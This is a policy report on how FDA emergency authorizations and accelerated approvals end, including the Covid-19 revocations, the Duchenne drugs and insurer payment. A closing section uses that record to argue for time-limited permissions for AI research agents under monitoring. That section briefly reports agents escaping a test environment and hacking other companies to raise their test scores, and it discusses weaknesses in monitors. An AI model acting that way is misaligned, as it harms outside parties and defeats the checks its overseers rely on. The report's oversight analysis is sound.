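An American emergency use authorization has no fixed end date, unlike the conditional approvals for animal drugs and for cell therapies in Japan. FDA has ended some within months, while others are still in force more than ten years after the outbreak that prompted them.

### How an authorization begins and ends

Before the FDA can authorize a product for emergency use, the health secretary must declare that the circumstances justify it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21* (2021), that declaration is based on a finding of an emergency or threat by the secretary of homeland security, defence or health, depending on the threat.

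FDA must "periodically" review each authorization and check the product's progress towards ordinary approval. The law sets no interval for these reviews, and the authorization stays in force whether or not FDA does them. Once an authorization has lasted more than a year, the health department must explain to the company in writing what is holding up full approval and what the department and the company should each do about it. Unlike a European sponsor, the company does not have to apply for renewal.

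FDA can revoke an authorization when the product no longer meets the criteria for authorization, when the emergency is over, or when other circumstances make revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety. If the health secretary terminates the declaration, every authorization that depends on it ends. The secretary must announce a termination in advance so that companies have time to recover or dispose of unapproved products. Patients who are already taking such a product can continue if their doctor considers it necessary.

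Declarations used to expire after one year unless the health secretary renewed them. Congress removed that limit in March 2013, according to FDA's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Reauthorization Act of 2013 (PAHPRA) Medical Countermeasure (MCM)* (2014). The same law made it easier for FDA to authorize products before an emergency, so that health agencies could prepare to use them. With a yearly expiry, such an authorization might lapse before anyone needed the product.

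The old limit did not always keep authorizations short. The archive in FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* shows that an authorization for an anthrax vaccine lasted about a year from January 2005, and that those for the 2009 flu pandemic ended in June 2010. But every year from 2009 to 2012, the health secretary renewed the declaration for doxycycline, an antibiotic kept ready for an anthrax attack. In 2016 a standing order from FDA and instructions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made the two remaining doxycycline authorizations unnecessary. Ten years later, FDA still stated on its website that it "will" terminate them.

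### Why the authorizations outlived the public health emergency

The Covid-19 public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, but the emergency authorizations did not end with it. The health secretary had declared it in January 2020 under a different law from the one that governs the authorizations. That law allows the department to make grants and sign contracts in response to a crisis. Such a declaration expires after 90 days unless the secretary extends it, and successive secretaries kept extending this one for more than three years.

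The authorizations depend on four separate declarations from February and March 2020, according to FDA's *FAQs*. The declarations cover tests, protective masks, other medical devices, and drugs and vaccines, and none had an expiry date.

The health secretary deliberately kept the authorizations in force after the public health emergency ended. On 15 March 2023, eight weeks before it ended, the secretary amended the finding behind the four declarations so that it also covered a "significant potential" for an emergency. Before 2013, the secretary could make such a declaration only if there was a formal public health emergency.

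Keeping the authorizations made practical sense. The antiviral pill Paxlovid did not receive full approval for adults until 25 May 2023. If its authorization had ended with the public health emergency, doctors would have lost access to it for two weeks, for no medical reason. *Comparison of regulatory approval system for medicines in emergency* counts 23 drugs and vaccines that FDA had authorized for use in the pandemic by the end of July 2023. Five had full approval, five had lost their authorization, and 13 still relied on it.

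### What happened to the Covid-19 drugs and vaccines

FDA has since authorized one more drug, Pemgarda, bringing the total to 24. According to FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products*, six were still authorized in September 2026, and the agency had revoked the authorizations for the other 18.

| Outcome by September 2026 | Number | Products |
|---|---|---|
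| Still authorized | 6 | Paxlovid, Olumiant, Lagevrio, Kineret, Gohibic, Pemgarda |
| Revoked because the company asked or had stopped supplying the product | 9 | Five antibody treatments, the Janssen vaccine, two sedatives, one set of dialysis products |
| Revoked because the product was unlikely to work | 2 | Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine (one authorization), bamlanivimab alone |
| Revoked once the drug had full approval | 2 | Remdesivir, Actemra |
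| Revoked because approved supplies were sufficient | 1 | A dialysis solution |
| Revoked in August 2025 | 4 | Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines, convalescent plasma |

Half of the 18 revocations removed products that their makers no longer wanted to sell, so the total is less impressive beside the record of accelerated approval than it looks. Doubt about whether the product worked was FDA's main stated reason in only two cases.

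The faster of the two was hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had repeatedly promoted. On 28 March 2020 FDA authorized it and the related drug chloroquine for certain hospital patients with Covid-19 who could not join a clinical trial. The decision drew harsh criticism that FDA had put politics ahead of science, as The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) reports. Results announced in early June from the large British trial RECOVERY showed that hydroxychloroquine had not reduced deaths among hospital patients. FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June, 79 days after granting it, because it concluded that the drugs were unlikely to work against Covid-19 and that their risks, including serious heart problems, outweighed any benefit.

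No company stood to lose much from this decision. The authorization covered pills from the government's emergency stockpile. According to FDA's letter, the government agency that had requested the authorization also asked FDA to revoke it, and FDA did so the same day. Hydroxychloroquine also kept its ordinary approval for malaria, so doctors could still prescribe it for Covid-19.

In November 2020, FDA authorized bamlanivimab, a laboratory-made antibody from Eli Lilly, for people with mild or moderate Covid-19 who were at high risk of getting worse. The drug was meant to stop the virus from infecting cells, but resistant variants then spread across the United States, and doctors had no test to show which variant a patient had. FDA therefore revoked the authorization on 16 April 2021, just over five months after granting it. Patients still had alternatives because FDA had by then authorized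 two antibody combinations, one of which paired bamlanivimab with a second antibody.

Those combinations and three later antibody treatments eventually met the same problem, but FDA handled them differently, limiting where doctors could use them according to which variants were circulating. Evusheld, for example, could not be used anywhere in the country while resistant variants made up more than 90% of those in circulation. FDA could therefore stop the use of a drug without revoking its authorization, and allow it again if the variants changed. The formal revocations came in December 2023 and December 2024, after every batch had expired and the companies had requested them, so measuring FDA's speed by those dates would greatly underestimate it.

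### Covid-19 tests

The FDA authorized far more tests than drugs. *Recent findings and applications of biomedical engineering for COVID-19 diagnosis* reports that it had authorized 395 tests and sample collection kits by July 2021.

Many emergency authorizations ended for commercial reasons. In March 2022, FDA revoked authorizations for five tests whose makers said they were no longer distributing them, according to FDAnews' *FDA Revokes Five Authorizations for COVID-19 Diagnostics* (2022). Citeline's *FDA Revokes EUA For Curative Test, Slew Of Other COVID-19 Products* describes 16 revocations, including some for face masks and decontamination systems, as part of a trend of companies asking to give up their authorizations. AHA's *FDA revokes EUAs for two SARS-CoV-2 tests* reports that two more tests lost their authorizations because no unexpired kits remained.

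A company's request for withdrawal can also conceal a problem with the product. Roche asked FDA in March 2017 to withdraw its LightMix test for Zika virus, citing both "technical performance and business considerations", and FDA revoked the authorization three days later. If Roche had cited only business reasons, the test would have looked like any other unprofitable product. The number of requested withdrawals is therefore a poor guide to how many tests worked badly.

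### The vaccine decision of August 2025

FDA revoked the emergency authorizations for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax Covid-19 vaccines on 27 August 2025, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) followed on 2 October. All three companies had fully approved vaccines for the disease by then, so the revocations could have been routine.

FDA's revocation of the emergency authorizations for Covid-19 vaccines was controversial because the approvals covered fewer people than the authorizations had. On the same day, FDA approved the updated vaccines only for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a condition that puts them at higher risk from Covid-19. Pfizer's approval started at age five, which left Moderna's as the only vaccine for younger children, and only for those at higher risk. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. presented the revocations as the end of authorizations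 that had been used to justify vaccine mandates. The American Academy of Pediatrics objected that it would be harder for parents to protect healthy young children.

FDA's leaders had already argued that new trials were needed to show that healthy younger people still benefited from further doses. Whether they did was a reasonable scientific question, since most people had some immunity by 2025, but it was a different question from whether the emergency was over. Healthy children under five also had no approved vaccine to replace the authorized one. FDA published a memorandum with each revocation letter, but it did not have to defend its reasoning at a hearing before it acted.

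### Why revocation can be quick

The law does not require a hearing before FDA revokes an emergency authorization. FDA must publish its reasons, but the statute leaves the decision to "agency discretion", which makes it hard to challenge in court. By contrast, Makena's owners were able to contest its withdrawal for two and a half years.

The evidence also came faster than it usually does for cancer drugs. So many people were in hospital with Covid-19 in the spring of 2020 that a trial could enrol thousands of them within weeks, and patients either recovered or died soon afterwards. Laboratories could test an antibody against a new variant without waiting for a clinical trial.

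Companies also had little reason to resist revocation. The US government bought much of the supply, so a company's sales could end when the government stopped ordering. Janssen asked FDA to withdraw its vaccine on 22 May 2023, after the government's last doses had expired and there was no demand for more, and FDA revoked the authorization ten days later. The companies that lost authorizations in August 2025 still had approved vaccines to sell. These cases do not show how FDA would handle a company whose only product was an emergency drug that still sold well. The law would let FDA act quickly, but patients who believed in the drug would still protest.

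### Tests from earlier outbreaks

FDA has discretion to revoke an emergency authorization quickly or leave it in place. It authorized 37 tests for five earlier disease threats, and 27 of them (73%) were still authorized in July 2026, according to FDA's archive and the list of current authorizations in its *Emergency Use Authorization*.

| Threat | Date of declaration | Tests still authorized | Authorizations ended |
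|---|---|---|---|
| H7N9 bird flu | April 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| MERS, a coronavirus disease | May 2013 | 2 | 0 |
| Ebola | August 2014 | 8 | 3 |
| Enterovirus D68 | February 2015 | 0 | 1 |
| Zika | February 2016 | 14 | 6 |

Of the ten that ended, six became unnecessary because FDA had allowed the test, or a version of it, onto the ordinary market. Three ended at the maker's request. Only the test for enterovirus D68, which causes respiratory illness, lost its authorization because the health secretary terminated the declaration. That happened in February 2023, almost eight years after FDA authorized the test.

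FDA has updated some of the surviving authorizations. It reissued the one for the CDC's Zika antibody test in September 2023 and changed the terms for a test from Abbott in 2024. There is a sensible case for keeping a few tests ready in case a disease returns, and a test that nobody orders does little harm. But four of the 14 Zika tests have no recorded changes since FDA authorized them in 2016 and 2017, so it is hard to tell whether anyone still needs them.

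Emergency authorization requires that no adequate approved alternative be available. This requirement could end old authorizations as approved products arrive, but FDA has applied it narrowly. When InBios got ordinary marketing permission for its Zika antibody test in May 2019, FDA revoked the emergency authorization for that test but not for its competitors' tests. Three competitors kept their authorizations until FDA cleared their own tests over the next 13 months. The CDC's test still has its authorization, although four tests with ordinary marketing permission now detect the same type of antibody. An approved alternative therefore does not automatically end an authorization, though there may be reasons for this, such as doubts about whether the other tests are available in sufficient numbers.

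In April 2017, FDA issued an emergency authorization for Rafa Laboratories' atropine injector, which soldiers or civilians could use after nerve gas poisoning. It approved a version of the injector in July 2018, but the emergency authorization was still in force eight years later, perhaps to cover injectors already in stock.

### The end of the Covid-19 declarations

On 29 June 2026 the health secretary determined that the circumstances behind the four Covid-19 declarations no longer existed. The three declarations for tests, masks and other devices end on 26 December 2026, and the one for drugs and vaccines ends on 29 June 2027. All four were still in force in early December 2026, more than three and a half years after the public health emergency ended.

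Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) reports that the department's main reason for the decision was that approved treatments are now widely available. Kennedy said he hoped it would reinforce confidence that "emergency authorities are temporary and targeted", according to Respiratory Therapy. The department has also begun to use the same powers for new threats. It issued a declaration in August 2025 for drugs against screwworm in animals, and another in 2026 after the defence secretary found a heightened risk of attacks on US forces, according to ASPR's *Declaration That Circumstances Exist Justifying an Authorization* (2026).

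Device makers have had a long time to prepare. Texas Medical Association's *FDA Proposes Transition Plan for Medical Devices Granted COVID Emergency Approval* describes FDA's December 2021 proposal to give them about six months to obtain ordinary marketing permission once the end of the emergency authorizations was approaching. FDA finalised its transition plan in March 2023, more than three years before the department set an end date. The notice period in 2026 is 180 days.

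Some devices can stay on sale for longer. According to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* (2026), if FDA accepts a company's application for ordinary permission before 26 December, it does not intend to object to continued sales until it decides. A company that has not applied must stop selling. Acceptance means only that FDA has agreed to review the application, so a test maker whose application FDA accepts on 20 December could go on selling well into 2027, even if FDA eventually turns the test down.

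Like similar rules in Europe and Japan, this rule prevents a useful product from leaving the market because of a backlog at the agency. It also means that sales may not stop on the date an authorization ends.

The transition plan covers only devices. Drug makers instead have a year's notice, and the end of the declaration will affect the six remaining drugs differently. Paxlovid and Olumiant have full approval for adults and need their authorizations only for younger patients. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* lists remdesivir and Actemra as approved for certain children, so some of those patients could take these drugs instead. Lagevrio, an antiviral pill, has had an emergency authorization since December 2021 but not full approval. FDA allows it only for high-risk adults who cannot get or safely take the alternatives, so relatively few patients should depend on it.

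The hardest case is Pemgarda, which helps prevent Covid-19 in people whose immune systems are too weak to respond well to a vaccine. No FDA-approved drug does that. If Pemgarda does not get full approval by 29 June 2027, its authorization will end even if FDA still believes that its benefits outweigh its risks. The law would let existing patients continue if their doctors thought it necessary, but new patients could not start it.

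## Patients, prescribers and payers while the evidence is missing

Two studies of American cancer patients suggest that doctors prescribe a drug less after its confirmatory trial fails, but that many patients still start taking it while it remains approved. A slow withdrawal may therefore do harm.

### What doctors do after a failed trial

In *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023) used the medical records of 4,342 patients with advanced cancer, most of whom went to community clinics. They measured how often eligible patients starting a new treatment received a drug for one of five indications that companies later withdrew after a negative trial. The median time from approval to withdrawal was 46 months. Between approval and withdrawal, these drugs made up 26.1% of treatment starts. The share fell from 35.5% before the negative trial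 was published to 15.7% between publication and withdrawal.

For four of the five indications, publication came before withdrawal:

| Drug and cancer | Negative trial published | Indication withdrawn | Share of starts before publication | Share of starts from publication to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tecentriq, bladder | February 2018 | March 2021 | 39.7% | 12.8% |
| Keytruda, stomach | June 2018 | July 2021 | 71.4% | 38.6% |
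| Opdivo, liver | October 2019 | July 2021 | 55.6% | 20.3% |
| Tecentriq, breast | July 2021 | September 2021 | 24.1% | 8.6% |

Use fell by about half or more in each case after the negative trial was published, but some approvals lasted so long that many patients still started treatment. The study's percentages imply that about 420 of the 1,361 treatment starts (31%) came after publication. For Keytruda in stomach cancer, the figure was about 86 of 101, because the trial was published less than nine months after the approval and the indication remained approved for another three years.

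The fifth indication, Opdivo for small cell lung cancer, was by contrast withdrawn in December 2020, four months before the trial was published. Opdivo made up 23.6% of treatment starts before the withdrawal and apparently only 2.5% in the four months after it. This suggests that formal withdrawal ends much of the use that continues after a trial fails, though this is only one drug, and many doctors probably knew the result before publication.

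Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes a second study, in which Catherine Hwang and colleagues in Boston followed the use of three drugs among 762,752 commercially insured patients: Tecentriq for breast and bladder cancer, idelalisib for follicular lymphoma, and Istodax for another lymphoma. Monthly use of idelalisib was rising by 52 per million patients before the bad news and later fell by 63 per million. Istodax went from a rise of 86 to a fall of 344, and Tecentriq for breast cancer from a rise of 16 to a fall of 28.

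Hwang and colleagues conclude that use "responded quickly to cautionary signals". However, Craven says use fell after the approvals were withdrawn, which happened between one and 47 months after the trial results. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of regulators' decisions from the effects of other events, such as the arrival of a competing drug. Parikh and colleagues' study has the same problem.

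Some of the remaining use of Istodax was probably sensible, because the trial included patients with several types of lymphoma and there was some evidence that the drug helped certain types.

Several insurers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they had relaxed their controls on cancer drugs because patients so often won on appeal, and that this made it hard to limit a drug's use even after its trial had failed. If so, the decline came more from doctors prescribing less than from insurers refusing to pay, and patients whose doctors are slow to react have little protection until the approval ends.

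### When the whole drug disappears

All the drugs in these two studies stayed on the market for other diseases. American doctors may prescribe a drug off-label, meaning for a use the FDA has not approved. So a patient who seems to be doing well can often stay on the drug after the indication is withdrawn, if someone pays for it. This makes a mistaken withdrawal less harmful and also allows some use to continue after a correct one.

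When a drug loses its only approved use, patients cannot keep taking it. Oxbryta received accelerated approval for sickle cell disease in 2019, at an estimated net price of about $93,000 a year. Later data showed that patients taking it had more of the painful crises the disease causes and a greater risk of death, and Pfizer took it off the market in 2024. The liver drug Ocaliva left the market the following year. The safety evidence gave good reason to act in both cases, but every patient had to stop, including any who had been doing well.

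The studies of cancer drugs provide little evidence about drugs with only one approved use. Doctors may be more reluctant to give up a drug when they have nothing else to offer, so prescribing could fall less after a failed trial. The official decision to keep or withdraw the drug matters more in these cases, whether or not it is right.

### What Medicare, Medicaid and insurers pay

Pink Sheet's *OIG Accelerated Approval Report Spotlights Financial Costs Ahead Of Congressional Debate* reported the Inspector General's estimate that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials, which works out at about $4.5 billion a year. Not all of this was wasted, because the patients would otherwise have needed other treatment.

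Spending on known failures is much lower. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that Medicare spent $224 million between 2017 and 2019, or about $75 million a year, on uses of ten cancer drugs that later lost their accelerated approvals. The two estimates cover different drugs and programmes, so their ratio means little. But they suggest that late evidence costs more than slow removal after a failed trial, at least for public programmes.

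The insurer Independence Blue Cross announced that it would not cover drugs with accelerated approval for their first 18 months. This policy saves money, but it is a poor way to separate good drugs from bad ones. Cancer drugs that win full approval typically take about three years to get it, so in most cases the insurer would start paying before the evidence arrived, and its customers would have to wait for drugs that work. Such policies seem to be uncommon. Three studies found that insurers' restrictions depend mostly on a drug's price, and to some extent on its value for money, rather than on whether the FDA approved it quickly.

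Patients also pay part of the price themselves and have no way to recover the money if the drug turns out not to work.

### Linking the price to the evidence

ICER, the drug-assessment body, has proposed making a drug's price depend more on what it does for patients. Earlier proposals, including some from ICER's 2021 paper and from the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, would have required rebates until the confirmatory trial was complete, or held the price near the cost of production. Kaltenboeck and colleagues (2026) accept some of the objections to these ideas, such as that companies can set a higher list price to offset an expected rebate.

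The new paper makes three main proposals on payment:

- Insurers would cover a drug with accelerated approval only if its price was no higher than the expected value of its benefits to patients. The price could then rise or fall as evidence arrived.
- For the most uncertain treatments, payment would depend on how patients did. Insurers would use a standard contract and pool their data.
- Patients with no alternative beyond supportive care would not have to pay a share of the cost, whatever kind of approval the drug had.

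Zynteglo, a gene therapy for an inherited blood disorder, shows how the second proposal might work. Its maker proposed a total price of $2.1 million, spread over five annual payments. ICER calculated that the therapy would be good value at that price if the company returned 80% of it for patients who still needed blood transfusions during those five years.

Manufacturers object that price limits would be hardest on small companies, which use early sales to pay for confirmatory trials. Even a company that ran its trial honestly and promptly could lose money if the drug failed. Manufacturers also say it is hard to choose an outcome to base payment on when a disease affects patients in different ways. Some doubt that better evidence would persuade insurers to pay, and accuse them of using unfinished trials as an excuse to restrict access.

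Insurers also complain that the refunds in contracts based on results are small compared with the price, and that a bankrupt company cannot pay them. Some companies have cancelled contracts when their drugs performed badly. Insurers would rather hold back part of the payment until the patient improves, but most manufacturers find this unacceptable.

The objection about small companies is strong for very rare diseases, but a lower price before confirmation would also change the incentive to delay. In the invented example, two companies each earn $200 million a year before the trial result and $210 million after a success, and both gained from waiting. If a lower initial price cut the profit before the result to $100 million and the profit after a success stayed the same, a company with a 90% chance of success would expect to lose $89 million from a year's delay instead of gaining $11 million.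 A company with a 20% chance would still gain from delay, but it would gain $58 million instead of $158 million. Lower initial prices could therefore encourage companies with good drugs to finish their trials, but regulators would still have to deal with weak drugs.

### How people come to rely on an unproven drug

The longer a drug stays on sale, the harder it is to withdraw, even if the evidence does not improve. Patients organise their treatment around it, doctors get used to prescribing it, and the company comes to depend on the income. Companies with one main product, such as Makena's owners, have the most to lose.

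Reliance on a drug can also hinder the trial needed to confirm its benefit. FDA approved Folotyn for a rare lymphoma in 2009, before its confirmatory trials had started. It then became part of standard treatment, which made recruiting patients increasingly hard. The drug also changed owners in 2019. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the new trial will not finish until 2030, 21 years after the approval.

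Patient advocates told the same researchers that people often don't realise their drug has only accelerated approval, and that a withdrawal can take them by surprise. Patients in a confirmatory trial must give informed consent, and independent monitors can stop the trial if too many people are harmed. Patients who get the same drug from their own doctor have neither protection. ICER suggests asking them for consent too. This would take time that doctors already lack, but patients who had agreed to take a drug on provisional evidence would be better prepared for its withdrawal.

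### The Duchenne drugs

All these sources of reliance exist for the American drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Most boys with the disease can no longer walk by their early teens, and their breathing and hearts then weaken. Sarepta sells three drugs that make cells skip a faulty section of the gene for dystrophin, so the cells can make a shorter version of the protein. FDA gave accelerated approval to Exondys 51 in 2016, Vyondys 53 in 2019 and Amondys 45 in 2021. Each is used only for boys with particular mutations.

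ESSENCE, the confirmatory trial of the two newer drugs, took nine years, and Sarepta Therapeutics (2025) announced the results on 3 November 2025. The trial compared the drugs with placebo in 225 boys aged six to 13, and its main measure was how quickly they could climb four steps after 96 weeks. Treated boys did slightly better, by 0.05 steps per second, but if the drugs had no effect, a difference at least that large would still arise by chance in about three trials out of ten (p = 0.309).

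Sarepta blamed the pandemic, during which many boys missed doses. When it excluded the 57 participants whose treatment overlapped with the worst period of the pandemic, the difference grew to 0.11 steps per second (p = 0.09). Missed doses could hide a benefit, but the company did this analysis after the fact and the result was still not statistically significant, according to Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*. A later version excluded only about 23 boys, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Accepts Sarepta's sNDAs for Casimersen and Golodirsen for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026). These results are open to the same doubt as the subgroup results for Pepaxto.

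Less than a year before the results, Sarepta had also changed the trial's main measure, which was originally how far boys could walk in six minutes. The drugs made no significant difference to that either. The drugs did significantly increase dystrophin, the surrogate endpoint on which FDA had approved them. ESSENCE therefore gives some support to the FDA reviewers of Exondys 51 who had doubted that such small increases would help patients.

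The company also cites records from ordinary medical practice. It says, for example, that patients on Vyondys 53 needed a ventilator at night 7.5 years later than others. A two-year trial could easily miss a benefit that takes many years to appear. However, these comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because families who manage to get an expensive drug and keep up weekly infusions may also have better medical care, or sons whose disease is progressing slowly.

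Sales suggest that few patients stopped treatment. The three drugs brought in $238.5 million in the quarter before the results and $230.6 million in the second quarter of 2026 (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026), a fall of only 3%. These figures include Exondys 51, which ESSENCE did not test, and sales are an imperfect guide to the number of patients. Even so, the response looks much weaker than with the cancer drugs. The drugs seem fairly safe, and a family that stopped would have few other treatments to try. New treatments are also slow to arrive. In November, FDA rejected another treatment, deramiocel, for the second time and accused its maker of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026).

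Sarepta has a financial incentive to defend the drugs. They earned $965.6 million in 2025 (Sarepta Therapeutics, 2026), and the company's only other product on sale, the gene therapy Elevidys, treats the same disease. Sarepta's chief executive at the time told investors he did not believe "there's a risk of losing marketing authorization".

### Elevidys and the protests of 2025

Elevidys costs $3.2 million for a single treatment. FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2023 for young children who could still walk. Its confirmatory trial then missed its main goal. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys improved by 2.6 points and those on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. The treated boys did better on some other measures, such as the time they took to stand up, and families said these gains mattered. In 2024 FDA gave Elevidys full approval for patients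 who could walk and accelerated approval for those who couldn't.

In June 2025, Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys to patients who could not walk, after a second patient died of acute liver failure. In July, the FDA asked it to stop all shipments. Parents protested, and after about a week the FDA allowed treatment to resume for patients who could still walk. Of 14 patients who had cancelled infusions during the pause, 11 had the treatment in August.

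Kaltenboeck and colleagues blame much of the backlash on FDA not following its normal procedure, which would have let families comment. The criticism is fair, but that procedure took more than seven months even in its fastest case, and waiting that long after several deaths would have been hard to defend. FDA could have explained itself better and still acted quickly.

Despite the protests, the label now covers only patients who can walk. It no longer includes those who cannot, a use FDA had added under accelerated approval. Sarepta hopes to win that use back and is testing whether a drug that suppresses the immune system can protect the liver. Regulators and the company agreed on the removal because patients had died. There is no comparable harm with the exon-skipping drugs, only a lack of proof that they help.

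### What a patient who is doing well could lose

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy* (2026) describes Billy Ellsworth, who receives Exondys 51 at a local hospital, as "bucking the odds". The article opens with him twisting the cap off a bottle of Gatorade, which many men with Duchenne are too weak to do.

Nobody can tell whether Ellsworth owes this to the drug. Duchenne progresses at very different speeds in different patients, so some would do unusually well without treatment. He cannot safely find out by stopping, because any muscle he lost would probably not come back. Continuing takes some time and carries a small risk of side effects, but if he stops, he might lose the use of his hands. Even a patient who thought the drug had only a one-in-ten chance of working could reasonably want to stay on it.

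A regulator also has to consider new patients, who would be starting weekly infusions that may do nothing, and insurers, who would be paying for them with money that could buy effective care. These are good reasons to stop new treatment, but weaker reasons to take the drug away from someone who is stable. Regulators could keep new patients off the drug and let current ones continue, as Canada has done for a limited time with Tavneos. But a company might not keep making a drug for a shrinking group of patients, and insurers might refuse to pay for one that had lost its approval.

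Patient groups usually ask for flexibility, and regulators have often granted it. Translarna, another Duchenne drug, stayed on sale in Europe for more than eight years after its required study failed to confirm a benefit. In June 2026 the FDA agreed to consider full approval for Vyondys 53 and Amondys 45. Pat Furlong, founder of Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD), praised both the agency's "regulatory adaptability" and its commitment to rigour, according to PPMD's *FDA Accepts sNDAs to Review Traditional Approval* (2026).

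FDA has not said that the evidence is good enough; it told Sarepta this "will be a matter of review", according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Plans FDA Run for Duchenne Exon Skippers Despite Confirmatory Trial Failure*. FDA expects to decide by 28 February 2027. Until then both drugs remain on sale, as does Exondys 51, which still had only accelerated approval in August 2026, almost ten years after FDA granted it. Even if FDA rejects the applications, it could leave the two newer drugs on sale while it waits for more data, as it did at first with Ocaliva.

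## What the drug record implies for time-limited permissions for AI research agents

AI companies face a problem like the drug regulators', because they put agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves, to work before anyone has full evidence of how those agents will behave. Companies increasingly use agents to help develop the next generation of AI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's software.

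A time-limited permission would let an agent do research and development by itself for a set period, such as 90 days, while people monitored its work. The permission would then end unless the evidence supported renewing it, so nobody would have to prove the agent was dangerous to stop it.

The stakes are highest when the agent's job is to improve AI. If models could build better successors without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement, development might move too fast for people to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this could bring enormous benefits in science and medicine but might also increase the risk of humans losing control.

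### Who has proposed something similar

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes the closest design, in which an agent's permissions depend on evidence that is both valid and applicable to current conditions. Suppose a company tests a trading agent in calm markets and the markets then collapse. The test results are still valid but no longer apply, so the system might lower the agent's trading limits or require a person to approve each trade. It would also reject trades approved under the old limits but not yet carried out. New evidence could restore the agent's permissions, up to a ceiling its owner sets.

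Shajari tested this only on simulated trading and does not claim that it would prevent harm elsewhere. The design also responds mainly to changes in evidence and conditions, so it is not quite a permission with an end date. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests a simpler arrangement in which agents get standing permissions based on, for example, an active safety certification. However, it recommends this for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and research on new AI models does not really fit that description.

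Two better-known proposals from 2026 concern the pace of AI development. The July statement "Pacing the Frontier" called for the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The bill written in response, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct a federal centre to track how far AI systems are developing their own successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides. The statement did not call for permissions that expire, and the bill does not appear to create any.

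In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a law for the most advanced AI developers. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises its main parts. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training an advanced model or using it internally, and outside testers could block both training and release. Companies would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

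Amodei's wait is almost the reverse of a time-limited permission. It keeps a new model out of this research at first, then lets it in, apparently with no end date. Critics also find the wait too short. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by only 12 weeks.

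Others have compared AI oversight directly with drug approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering a system in which advanced models need a regulator's approval. Biometric Update describes a 2025 bill in Congress that would have put such approvals inside the Department of Energy. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said new models should be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). According to Just Security, Mike Posner of New York University had made a similar proposal.

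The White House chose a weaker policy. The order President Trump signed in June provides for a voluntary review before release, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the final version gives the government 30 days for the review, down from 90. A review before release also comes too late for research agents, which can work inside a company for months before the public sees the model.

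### Matching the parts

Hassett's comparison implies that the AI company corresponds to the drug's sponsor. The other parallels here are between test scores and surrogate endpoints, monitored use and confirmatory trials, and research programmes and patients. These are inferences from the drug record, and Amodei, Hassett and Shajari did not propose them.

A company could get permission for an agent based on the agent's test scores. Like tumour shrinkage, these scores are quick to obtain but may not predict what matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found in 2025 that an agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the finding mainly shows how a score can mislead.

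Unlike a tumour being scanned, an agent can also improve its result by misbehaving. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to do better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anyone who grants permission based on test scores therefore needs to know how the agent achieved them.

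Monitored use would serve as the confirmatory trial, showing whether the agent did useful research and stayed within its limits on real projects. In a similar pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with a one-month assessment window.

A clean record over a short period is limited evidence that an agent is safe. If an agent completes 3,000 similar tasks without a serious violation, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tasks). At that rate, the agent would commit about 50 serious violations over its next 50,000 tasks. The calculation also assumes that the monitors catch every serious violation. METR reports that testers spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring at Anthropic, and later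 at OpenAI, and found new weaknesses in both.

A research programme can come to rely on an agent as patients and doctors rely on a drug. Anthropic's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. If permission to use an agent expired, they could not easily go back to writing code by hand, because the company would have planned its projects and staffing around the agent.

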